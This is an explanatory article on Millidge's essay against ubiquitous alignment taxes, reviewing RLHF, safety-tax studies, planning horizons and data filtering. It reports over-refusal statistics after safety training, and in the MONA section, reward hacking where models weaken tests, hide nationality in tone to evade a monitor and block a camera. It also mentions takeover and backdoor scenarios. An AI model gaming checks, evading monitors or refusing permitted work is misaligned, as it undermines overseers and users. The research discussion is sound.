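# Beren Millidge's "Against ubiquitous alignment taxes"

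## The essay and the argument it disputes

"Against ubiquitous alignment taxes" is a short essay by the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge. He published it on his personal blog on 5 March 2023 and posted it the next day to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The essay disputes a common argument in AI safety. According to that argument, developers will refuse to use any safety method that works by restricting an AI system's capabilities, or they will use it and lose to competitors who refused. Millidge thinks people apply this argument "too liberally", and he gives four reasons.

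Millidge wrote the essay while he was head of research at Conjecture, a London company. He ran a small team there that worked on AI alignment, mostly by studying the inner workings of language models. He left in May 2023, helped found the safety organisation Apollo Research, and in July co-founded Zyphra, a company that trains its own models. AMD, the chipmaker whose hardware Zyphra uses, listed him as Zyphra's chief scientist in 2026.

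The essay takes about two minutes to read and contains no measurements. By June 2026 it had 59 points (a tally of readers' votes) and 10 comments on LessWrong, according to the forum's reference entry *Alignment Tax*. Other posts listed there have between 5 and 140 points.

### What an alignment tax is

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it tries to do what its developers and users want. The alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's entry on the term warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because developers may lose time, computing power or performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. In the best case, "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. In the worst case, "Max Tax", alignment destroys all performance, which leaves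 a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from September 2024, questioned whether No Tax is the best possible case, because aligning a system might improve its performance and so make the tax negative.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, described the idea of an alignment tax before it had that name. His page *aligning adds time*, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017, compares two projects with the same ideas and computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project needs one year, the careful one needs at least eighteen months; if the reckless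 one needs ten years, the careful one needs at least twelve. He supports this largely with comparisons to other trades. For example, he suggests that surgeons probably take at least 50% longer to operate on humans than they would to do similar work on large plants if they were free to kill one plant in ten.

The term *alignment tax* comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Wiktionary's entry traces the first recorded use to a talk he gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and notes that he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. In the talk, Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He also distinguished two ways of dealing with it, which the EA Forum entry summarises. People can find ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate,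 or they can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are easier to align.

Machine learning researchers now often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two test scores:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval)

Here θ_pre is the model before safety training, θ_safe is the same model afterwards, and Φ is its score on a set of general tests, D_eval. If a model scores 80 before training, the tax is 3 points if it scores 77 afterwards and minus 2 if it scores 82. The definition is easy to apply, but it leaves out time and money, and the result depends on which tests the researchers choose. A model can lose points on a translation test and still become more useful to most of its users.

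### How developers align a language model

Millidge's main example is the language model, and his argument depends on how developers turn one into a product. They first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The base model learns a great deal from this training, but it has no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

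Instruction fine-tuning is the first correction. Developers collect examples of instructions paired with good responses and train the base model further on those. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare several of the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict how highly a person would rate any given output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings, usually with a penalty for straying from where it started. In symbols, training maximises

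E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the predicted rating of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, KL measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there to preserve what the model learned earlier. The whole stage is small beside the original training: *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a range of 100 million to 10 billion tokens, or fragments of words.

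Millidge describes RLHF as a technique that constrains capabilities, and researchers have measured this effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites research in which RLHF significantly reduced the diversity of a model's outputs. The paper attributes the loss to the standard training objective, whose target can only be a distribution with a single peak. Better engineering of the same objective would not remove the loss.

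### Three taxes and a way to measure one of them

Millidge does not name anyone who makes the argument he disputes. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, had recently published a careful version of it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A link to that essay appeared on LessWrong on 6 January 2023, two months before Millidge's essay.

Leike distinguishes three types of alignment tax. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate outputs. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

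He gives rough figures for the last two. He guesses that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost about 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense does not grow with the size of the model, so it should be a smaller share of the cost of larger ones. The delay had also shrunk, since OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3, and by the time of the post Leike thought three months would produce a pretty good model because the team could reuse data and code. He did not expect the delay to keep shrinking indefinitely, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and practice with the old ones will not shorten the delay.

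Millidge proposes measuring the performance tax in computing power. If an aligned model does worse than its unaligned counterpart on some task, the developer can often recover the loss by using more computation each time the model answers, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the best one. The tax is the extra computation as a percentage of what the unaligned model uses. If the aligned model must always generate two answers where the unaligned one needs only one ("best-of-2"), the computation doubles and the tax is 100%.

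Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but the figure should be 30% by his own definition. Out of every 100 tasks, 90 need one answer and 10 need four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100. His calculation counts the first answer to each best-of-4 task as extra, although the unaligned model would have generated it too.

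This measure is appealing because it converts a test score into the cost of running the model more times. It only works where more attempts can recover the lost performance. For example, best-of-4 doesn't help if a model refuses a legitimate request every time.

### The argument at its strongest

Leike then explains why companies might be unable to accept such a tax. If several companies sell access to language models of roughly equal ability, and one aligns its model more thoroughly but makes it worse at some task as a result, customers who care about that task have a reason to leave. Software developers can easily switch to another company's model. In such a market, he writes, even a 10% performance tax "might be prohibitive", because a company that is 10% more expensive than its rivals could lose many of its customers in the long run. Even a monopolist earns less from a weaker model, and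 loses revenue for each day it delays a product that people would already pay for.

Leike's real-world example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and gained more users. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other respects. One large difference was that anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, so the case fits his argument but is weak evidence for it.

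Christiano had put the competitive problem more starkly in *desiderata for ai alignment*, arguing that no developer can adopt an uncompetitive alignment technique alone. If safety reduces efficiency, then by default whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. He thinks regulation could in principle stop this race, but that enforcement is hard within one country and harder between countries, because a less careful country may overtake one that slows its own AI industry. He is also wary of guesses that a given loss of efficiency will be bearable, because it is easy to see that a safety method that forbids a useful technique is uncompetitive but very hard to know in advance by how much.

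How large an alignment tax is tolerable depends on who has to bear it. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano writes that society has a good chance of coping with a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but is unlikely to cope with a tenfold one. He calculates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply its holder's relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a small amount of unsafe investment would soon matter to everyone. His tolerance for a 10% gap is compatible with Leike's view, because Leike has in mind a single company facing its customers, while Christiano is thinking of a whole society, in which researchers may prefer to work on safer projects and governments can make unsafe ones slightly harder to run. An efficiency loss that would ruin one company acting alone may be tolerable if its rivals bear it too.

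Leike himself limits the argument to products in a competitive market. He thinks it is much weaker when developers use AI to do alignment research, since that work does not have to win customers. If the research needed for a new system would cost 1% of the system's development budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would add another 10% of the budget, for a total of only 11%.

### Where Millidge's four reasons apply

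The following reconstruction separates the argument into several parts. Neither Leike nor Millidge sets it out this way.

1. A technique that constrains an AI system reduces its capability.
2. A less capable system is worth less to the people who would buy or use it.
3. The market punishes any loss of value, so a developer who accepts one loses to a developer who does not.
4. Nobody can make all developers accept the same loss.

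If all four premises hold, developers will not widely adopt any technique that works by constraining a system. The conclusion does not follow if any premise is false, but a premise may hold for one technique and fail for another, so a single counterexample does not refute the argument in general.

Millidge's first reason concerns premises 1 and 2. He says capability is a collection of abilities rather than a single quantity, so a developer can restrict some abilities without affecting the rest. He also argues that restriction is often what makes a model valuable. He considers base models nearly useless for most paid work. Instruction fine-tuning and RLHF greatly narrow the text a model will produce, but a much larger share of that text is useful. If he is right, these techniques have the opposite effect from the one premise 2 claims.

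His second reason also concerns premise 2, but it applies to abilities that nobody wants to buy. His example is the well-known thought experiment in which an AI kills all humans so that it can fill the universe with paperclips. A system would choose this only if it gave weight to results billions of years away, and no customer today would pay for such a long planning horizon. Limiting the horizon should therefore take away almost none of the system's value to customers.

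Millidge's third reason is directed at premise 3, which he calls an efficient market argument. A small extra cost ruins a company only where competition is fierce enough to punish every inefficiency. Millidge expected the AI market to consist of a few large, rather conservative technology companies with plenty of slack, citing as evidence that OpenAI and Google seemed to have finished models they had not released. In his fourth reason, he denies premise 4. Governments can require every developer to bear the extra cost, as they do in other industries, and Millidge cites nuclear power as a case where safety rules can halt progress.

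The first two reasons are about the size of the tax, and the last two are about whether developers can bear it. This is close to Christiano's division between reducing the tax and paying it. The division matters because a company acting alone can benefit from a constraint that improves its product, but it cannot create an uncompetitive market or pass a law.

Millidge does not deny that alignment can carry a tax. In his fourth reason, he says governments "can (and should)" impose alignment taxes, and he accepts that this would slow development. He also limits his argument to techniques that work mainly by constraining what a system can do, so he largely does not address Yudkowsky's original concern. A company may find that RLHF makes its model far more valuable and still have to wait months for the result, while a less patient competitor releases something else.

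## Training that restricts a model and makes it more useful

Millidge's first reason is that fine-tuning narrows what a model tends to produce but makes a larger share of it useful. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, and fine-tuning moves probability from some texts to others without making any text impossible.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company wants a model to draft replies to its customers, and 5% of a base model's drafts are good enough to send. The company would need an average of 1/0.05 = 20 drafts to get a good one. If fine-tuning raises the share to 60%, the average falls to about 1.7. This saves a lot of computing power, but it may save even more labour, because somebody has to read the drafts, and reading 20 of them could take longer than writing the reply by hand.

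Now suppose that the company also wants a faster algorithm for sorting its orders, and that the base model suggests an excellent one in 0.1% of its attempts. If fine-tuning reduces that to 0.001%, the average search grows from 1,000 attempts to 100,000. The same training that cut the attempts needed for the first job by a factor of 12 has multiplied those needed for the second by 100. It helps when a person must read every answer, or when every answer goes straight to a user. It does the most harm when the buyer needs only one exceptional answer and a program can test them all and discard the rest.

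Millidge thinks most buyers will happily give up some generality for reliability. A LessWrong reader gave the supporting example of robots and driverless cars, which have essentially no economic value if they cause more damage than they save. Cars are an even better example than chatbots because users can ignore a chatbot's bad answer but can't undo a collision.

### The early evidence

Two experiments from 2022 already supported Millidge's argument when he wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the example responses and the rankings. The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The contractors then compared outputs on prompts from customers whose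 data the team had kept out of training.

Human labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt carefully chosen to make it follow instructions. Like fine-tuning, a good prompt narrows what a base model produces, so prompting alone provided some of the benefit, though clearly not all of it.

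InstructGPT also paid a performance tax. RLHF made it worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, at choosing sensible endings for short passages and at translating French into English. The team reduced these losses by adding a term to the quantity that RLHF maximises:

γ · E[log π(x)]

Here x is a piece of GPT-3's original training text, π(x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to it, and γ sets the weight of the term. Training now rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well, as well as for writing responses the contractors would like. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on the passage endings but still scored lower on translation and reading comprehension. Increasing the penalty for differing from the starting model worked less well, because it lowered the predicted ratings and never fully restored the lost skills.

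Customers may hardly have noticed the remaining tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which standard tests focus on, made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So the model lost points on some tests but became much more useful, which is very close to what Millidge claims.

However, the training put helpfulness first. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when asked to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. The experiment is good evidence that users value a model restricted to doing what they ask, but much weaker evidence about restrictions that stop it from following instructions.

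The second experiment, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), included restrictions of that kind. Workers first asked Anthropic's models for help and chose the better of two responses. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the models into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. The researchers trained models of several sizes on both sets of judgements and compared them on general tests with versions that hadn't had this training.

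RLHF made the small models worse on a wide variety of tests, which the paper describes as "severe" alignment taxes. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved, and the researchers put the dividing line at about 10 billion. The improvement appeared when the prompt contained no worked examples. When it included a few, the large models did about as well as their counterparts without RLHF. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught them to recognise what kind of answer a question required, and did not add much knowledge.

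Bai and colleagues also found that helpfulness and harmlessness could conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both largely solved the problem, and larger models performed better with this mixture. The researchers concluded that there was little reason to release a model without training it to be helpful and harmless, and warned that experiments on small models could be misleading about large ones.

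### Where a tax still appears

Both of those experiments are four years old, and neither involved a reasoning model. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to reason at length. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning written by another model.

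Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.40% on three tests of mathematics and science. Its average fell to 56.31% after SafeChain and 32.49% after DirectRefusal. The model had scored 40.76% before reasoning training, so training on 1,000 refusals removed all the gain from that training. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other models of the same size. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

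| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59% | 35.35% | 51.52% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 55.56% | 40.40% | 54.55% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49% | 34.85% | 41.41% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal greatly reduced the accuracy of all three models but made them much safer. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by eight points and made it no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only about one point from SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspected this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, since training a model on text that resembles its own might harm its accuracy less.

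Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten data. Its share of safe responses rose from 38.3% before training to 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rewritten data. A 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

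Their results were even more encouraging in a side experiment that trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. With the rewritten data, 98.7% of responses were safe, and the reasoning score rose slightly to 59.2%. So the huge losses from DirectRefusal seem to come largely from how researchers taught the refusals. However, Xie and colleagues mostly used 7-billion-parameter models and did not test reinforcement learning or models with 70 billion parameters or more.

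Their models had another problem that reasoning tests do not measure. After full training on the original DirectRefusal data, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only about half of a set of harmless questions worded to look dangerous, all of which it had answered before. It also kept repeating stock phrases from its training data, such as "I should not answer this question". The model lost both usefulness and variety, but the loss is narrow because it concerns refusals. The research on RLHF and diversity cited earlier bears more directly on whether alignment makes a model's stories or ideas more alike.

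Ordinary preference training can also incur an alignment tax. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already aligned, on human judgements collected by Bai and colleagues. They used a method that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. After training for helpfulness, the model's average on five general tests fell from 76.86 to 71.51. Its score for following precise instructions, which helpfulness training might be expected to raise, fell from 80.55 to 70.68.

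A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost only 2.31 points. Both models were small and already aligned, so the experiment measures the loss from a second round of training, using 2022 judgements that may have had little new to offer them. Kim and colleagues easily reduced the loss by training on less data. Llama lost 5.35 points after training on all the data, 2.09 after training on a random 5%, and 0.86 after training on a carefully chosen 5%. With the chosen 5%, it also agreed with human preferences slightly more often than after training on everything. When selecting the data, they favoured pairs of responses with similar lengths and pairs for which the model did not already have a strong preference.

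The most recent of these studies, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning and nearly eliminated the loss of reasoning. Their method compares two proposed changes to a model's parameters at each step, one that would make it safer (g_s) and one that would make it reason better (g_r). If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r

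The term ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative when the two changes conflict. For example, in a model with only two parameters, safety training might raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 4, a change of (3, −4), while reasoning training might raise the second by 1, a change of (0, 1). The product is −4, and the formula gives a corrected safety change of (3, 0). This still moves the model towards safety but no longer lowers the second parameter, which would harm its reasoning.

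*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a similar correction. It cautions that such conflicts are only one cause of the tax, and that poor data, badly calibrated refusals and the choice of tests can also contribute. Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their method kept most of its benefit when they switched the correction off.

With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests fell from 65.50% to 64.82%, while a 14-billion-parameter model's rose slightly. The smaller model dropped much further, by six points, on one of the two coding tests. The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. An alignment tax can therefore be small in a very large model, although this is only one test.

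The increase in refusals was harder to reverse. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and the version with nearly unchanged test scores refused 47.67%. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.33%. These requests are deliberately tricky, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. But a model that refuses a problem it can solve is no use to the person who asked, and an average of mathematics and coding scores would not reveal these refusals.

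### Whether RLHF is a special case

RLHF may be a typical alignment technique or an unusually lucky one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treats RLHF as an early example of a kind of technique that researchers could find more of. It argues that every major AI company uses RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because a company without it could not compete. Its authors do not think RLHF is a complete solution or will work for much more advanced systems, but they hope for other techniques that make AI safer and are so useful that even a purely profit-seeking developer would have to adopt them.

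Millidge also cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and performance. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training o1 this way, which leaves RLHF as the main example.

Another reader objected that RLHF raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the commercial gain may come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. He expected the model to become more capable if developers told raters to ignore harmlessness, and he noted that users already complain about refusals. Millidge replied that RLHF inherently improves both alignment and capability, and that it might be a stretch to call a refusal a lack of capability. He thought GPT-4 differed from its base model in far more than whether it would use rude words.

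The experiments support the reader in part. InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first and its users benefited greatly, while the models that Sun and colleagues trained for safety refused many harmless requests. The difference is less clear on general tests. Kim and colleagues trained Llama separately for harmlessness and for helpfulness, and it lost almost the same amount each time, 5.42 and 5.35 points respectively. Qwen lost more from helpfulness training. Harmlessness training does seem to have a drawback of its own, but mainly in what the model refuses to do.

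A different criticism applies equally to Millidge and the 2024 post. One reader argued that, for today's models, "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing, because a model that ignores instructions is neither. In his example of a real alignment tax, a base model sometimes writes professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while the aligned version reliably writes honest code at a novice's level. A buyer would then have to give up quality to get safety. Today's base models are useless for the more ordinary reason that they don't reliably follow instructions, so RLHF's success in fixing them is little evidence of how much quality would be lost in fixing a skilled but untrustworthy model.

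Other readers doubted that better products bring safe advanced AI any closer. One argued that alignment work could make models more useful on average even if safe advanced AI is much harder to build than the dangerous kind. RLHF, for instance, could make every company's models more profitable and speed up investment in AI without making it any easier to control a system more intelligent than its developers. The authors accepted this point. They said it was why they wanted techniques that would draw developers away from unsafe methods, and that they were not celebrating every incidental improvement from alignment research.

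A further objection was that RLHF makes matters worse by hiding failures, since it only trains away behaviour that people can recognise as bad. The reply accepted that good behaviour in current models does not show that anyone has solved alignment, but added that models without such training would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked, and that preventing this is worth something. Both points seem right, but the reply concerns misuse by people, while the objection concerns systems whose faults people cannot see.

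The size of the tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about AI strategy, uses "safety tax" to mean the investment in safety developers need to make to avoid a catastrophe. He expects it to be low for the first systems that are roughly as intelligent as humans, because they would struggle to build an independent base of power. For example, they would find it hard to gather enough computing power in secret, and a system trying to steer an AI company from within would have to evade people looking for it.

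Millidge expects the alignment tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then AI may be doing much of the research, and it may speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because capabilities progress is easier to score automatically and good safety research may need philosophical judgement that is hard to automate. He expects the tax to fall again at still higher levels, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of building safe ones.

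Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture. One reader questioned the last part, giving only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligent system would be philosophically competent by default, even if it were trying to do what people wanted. But only the rise in the tax matters for Millidge's first point. Fine-tuning could keep making products more valuable for years and then stop being enough when mistakes are most dangerous. For that reason, Cotton-Barratt wants political work to begin early, so that developers and governments can agree to accept a high alignment tax when they need to.

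## Limiting capabilities that few buyers want

Millidge's second reason is that nobody would pay for some dangerous abilities, such as planning billions of years ahead. His example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, an AI kills everyone because people might switch it off before it finishes turning the universe into paperclips. Since no customer needs an AI to plan that far ahead, Millidge thinks shortening its planning horizon would have an "essentially negligible" alignment tax.

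### What a discount rate can do

One way to shorten a planning horizon is to make a system value later results less. If a result keeps a fraction γ of its weight for each year of delay, then a payoff of size r that arrives after t years counts as

γ^t · r

At a discount rate of 10% a year, γ is 0.9. A payoff in three months keeps about 97% of its weight, one in ten years keeps 35%, and one in 100 years keeps about 0.003%. At this rate, the paperclip plan isn't worthwhile for the AI. Even 10^80 paperclips, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would be worth less than one paperclip today if they took more than about 1,750 years to make.

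Discounting works less well over shorter periods. The system may still choose a payoff in 100 years if it is about 38,000 times as large as anything the system could get today. A harmful plan that takes three months, such as stealing money or seizing control of a power grid, is almost as attractive as it would be without discounting.

A developer could choose a much higher discount rate, but a rate that cuts the weight of a payoff in three months to 1% also cuts the weight of a payoff in one month to 22%. A system like that would have little reason to work carefully on a project due next month, and customers would notice. A limit that rules out only plans lasting thousands of years barely reduces the system's usefulness, but tightening it would make the system much less useful well before it ruled out every dangerous plan.

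### The replies on LessWrong

One LessWrong reader would welcome a way to limit an advanced AI to three-month plans, but saw no reason to expect anyone to find one in time. The reader asked what progress researchers had made towards this in about 19 years of publishing on alignment. Someone replied with two methods, a high discount rate in the system's reward and Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services proposal. Drexler imagines many separate AI services that each do a limited job, instead of a single agent that pursues its own goals across the whole economy.

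Another comment favoured Drexler's modular designs even though they are less efficient, partly because they keep people involved in decisions. The commenter argued that people can oversee such systems more easily and check each part separately, which may make them more reliable and so more competitive. Modular systems would also have fewer opportunities to seek power. The commenter expected misaligned AI to cause small, local failures before any global catastrophe, and thought a public backlash against those failures could make the large companies more cautious.

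This is more practical than a discount rate because it does not require anyone to control what a system values. People could still complete a ten-year project by combining many services that each plan only a few days ahead. But the safety comes partly from the people who connect the services, and they are the slowest part of the process, so a company under pressure from rivals would be tempted to replace them.

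The commenter also objected that a working three-month limit might not protect humans. People could build a second superintelligent AI within those three months, so the first would still have a reason to treat them as a threat. The commenter thought that instead of killing everyone, the AI might "merely" destroy the electricity supply and cause enough chaos to prevent repairs. The limit would at least protect species in other solar systems, since the AI could not reach them in time.

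In the most damaging reply to Millidge's market claim, a commenter accepted that nobody wants a billion-year planner but pointed out that better planning and long-term coherence are valuable "all the way from minutes to years". A developer would therefore earn some extra income from each extension of the planning horizon, even if going too far would eventually lose money. The commenter compared this to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, making small gains while risking disaster.

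### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can partly test this objection. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If time horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in another 15 months.

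The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and changed the doubling time by less than 10% each time, but found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The results also depend heavily on the kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly exaggerate what models can do in real jobs. At an 80% success rate, he calculated that such estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

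None of these figures measures how far ahead a model plans. A person might need 27 hours to correct 2,000 unrelated entries in a spreadsheet without having to think beyond the next entry, while a financial adviser might need only ten minutes to recommend a pension that will pay out in 40 years. So METR's results do not show that models give any weight to distant outcomes.

They do show that AI systems are quickly becoming able to finish longer jobs, many of which require some planning. This supports the reader who expected developers to keep extending the horizon, at least from minutes to days. Millidge is still right that nobody is paying for plans that last a billion years, but a limit strict enough to matter for safety might take away something customers want.

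### An experiment in short-horizon training

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a more careful way of making a system short-sighted. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that need several steps, such as making a test easier and then passing it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its present reward plus its discounted later rewards:

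r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The first action can therefore pay off by making r₂ or r₃ easier to earn, even if no person would approve of how it does so. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes all the later rewards and replaces them with a single term:

r₁ + a₁

Here a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the first action will be later. The system can still learn to carry out long projects, but training encourages only steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

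In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them, but not for thorough tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. A customer would have preferred the MONA model, so in this case the short horizon had a negative alignment tax. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement.

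In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions using only the rewritten versions. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the information in its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The MONA model did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. Its score was still lower than the ordinary model's, so a lender who cared only about accuracy would see a performance tax.

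The third experiment used a simple grid in which a system earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, but the system could obstruct the camera's view and push in two blocks. Longer horizons made this cheating more common. When the overseer's guidance was poor, however, the system needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Shortening the horizon therefore preserves performance only if the overseer can look ahead fairly well.

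Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition". They give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have marked it down. Although Farquhar and colleagues invented MONA, they do not yet recommend it for today's systems, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking with less sacrifice.

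MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Reward hacking came back when the researchers based the overseer's approval on what happened after an action instead of on a prediction. And although MONA removes a reason to learn long-range schemes, it cannot guarantee that a system has no such schemes. Language models trained only to predict the next token learn to write coherent paragraphs, and long-term goals might also emerge from short-term training. Developers could then end up with a long-range planner that neither they nor their customers wanted.

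### Removing knowledge from the training data

Knowledge may be easier to remove than foresight, because developers choose a model's training data. In May 2023, two months after his essay, Millidge proposed excluding research on alignment and machine learning from that data. A model trained without any text about safety tests, for instance, should be less able to recognise one, and few customers would miss that knowledge.

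Removing knowledge of machine learning research, however, would deprive AI companies of something they value highly, because they now use their own models to help develop the next ones. Millidge's argument works much better for the alignment research than for the rest of his proposal.

The best evidence on filtering comes from another subject, biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured their success with relatively harmless exam questions. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. Their filter searched every document for suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text, while another version used a small language model to recheck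 some of these documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. These results are close to what Millidge predicts, although the researchers did not try to match the best models of that size.

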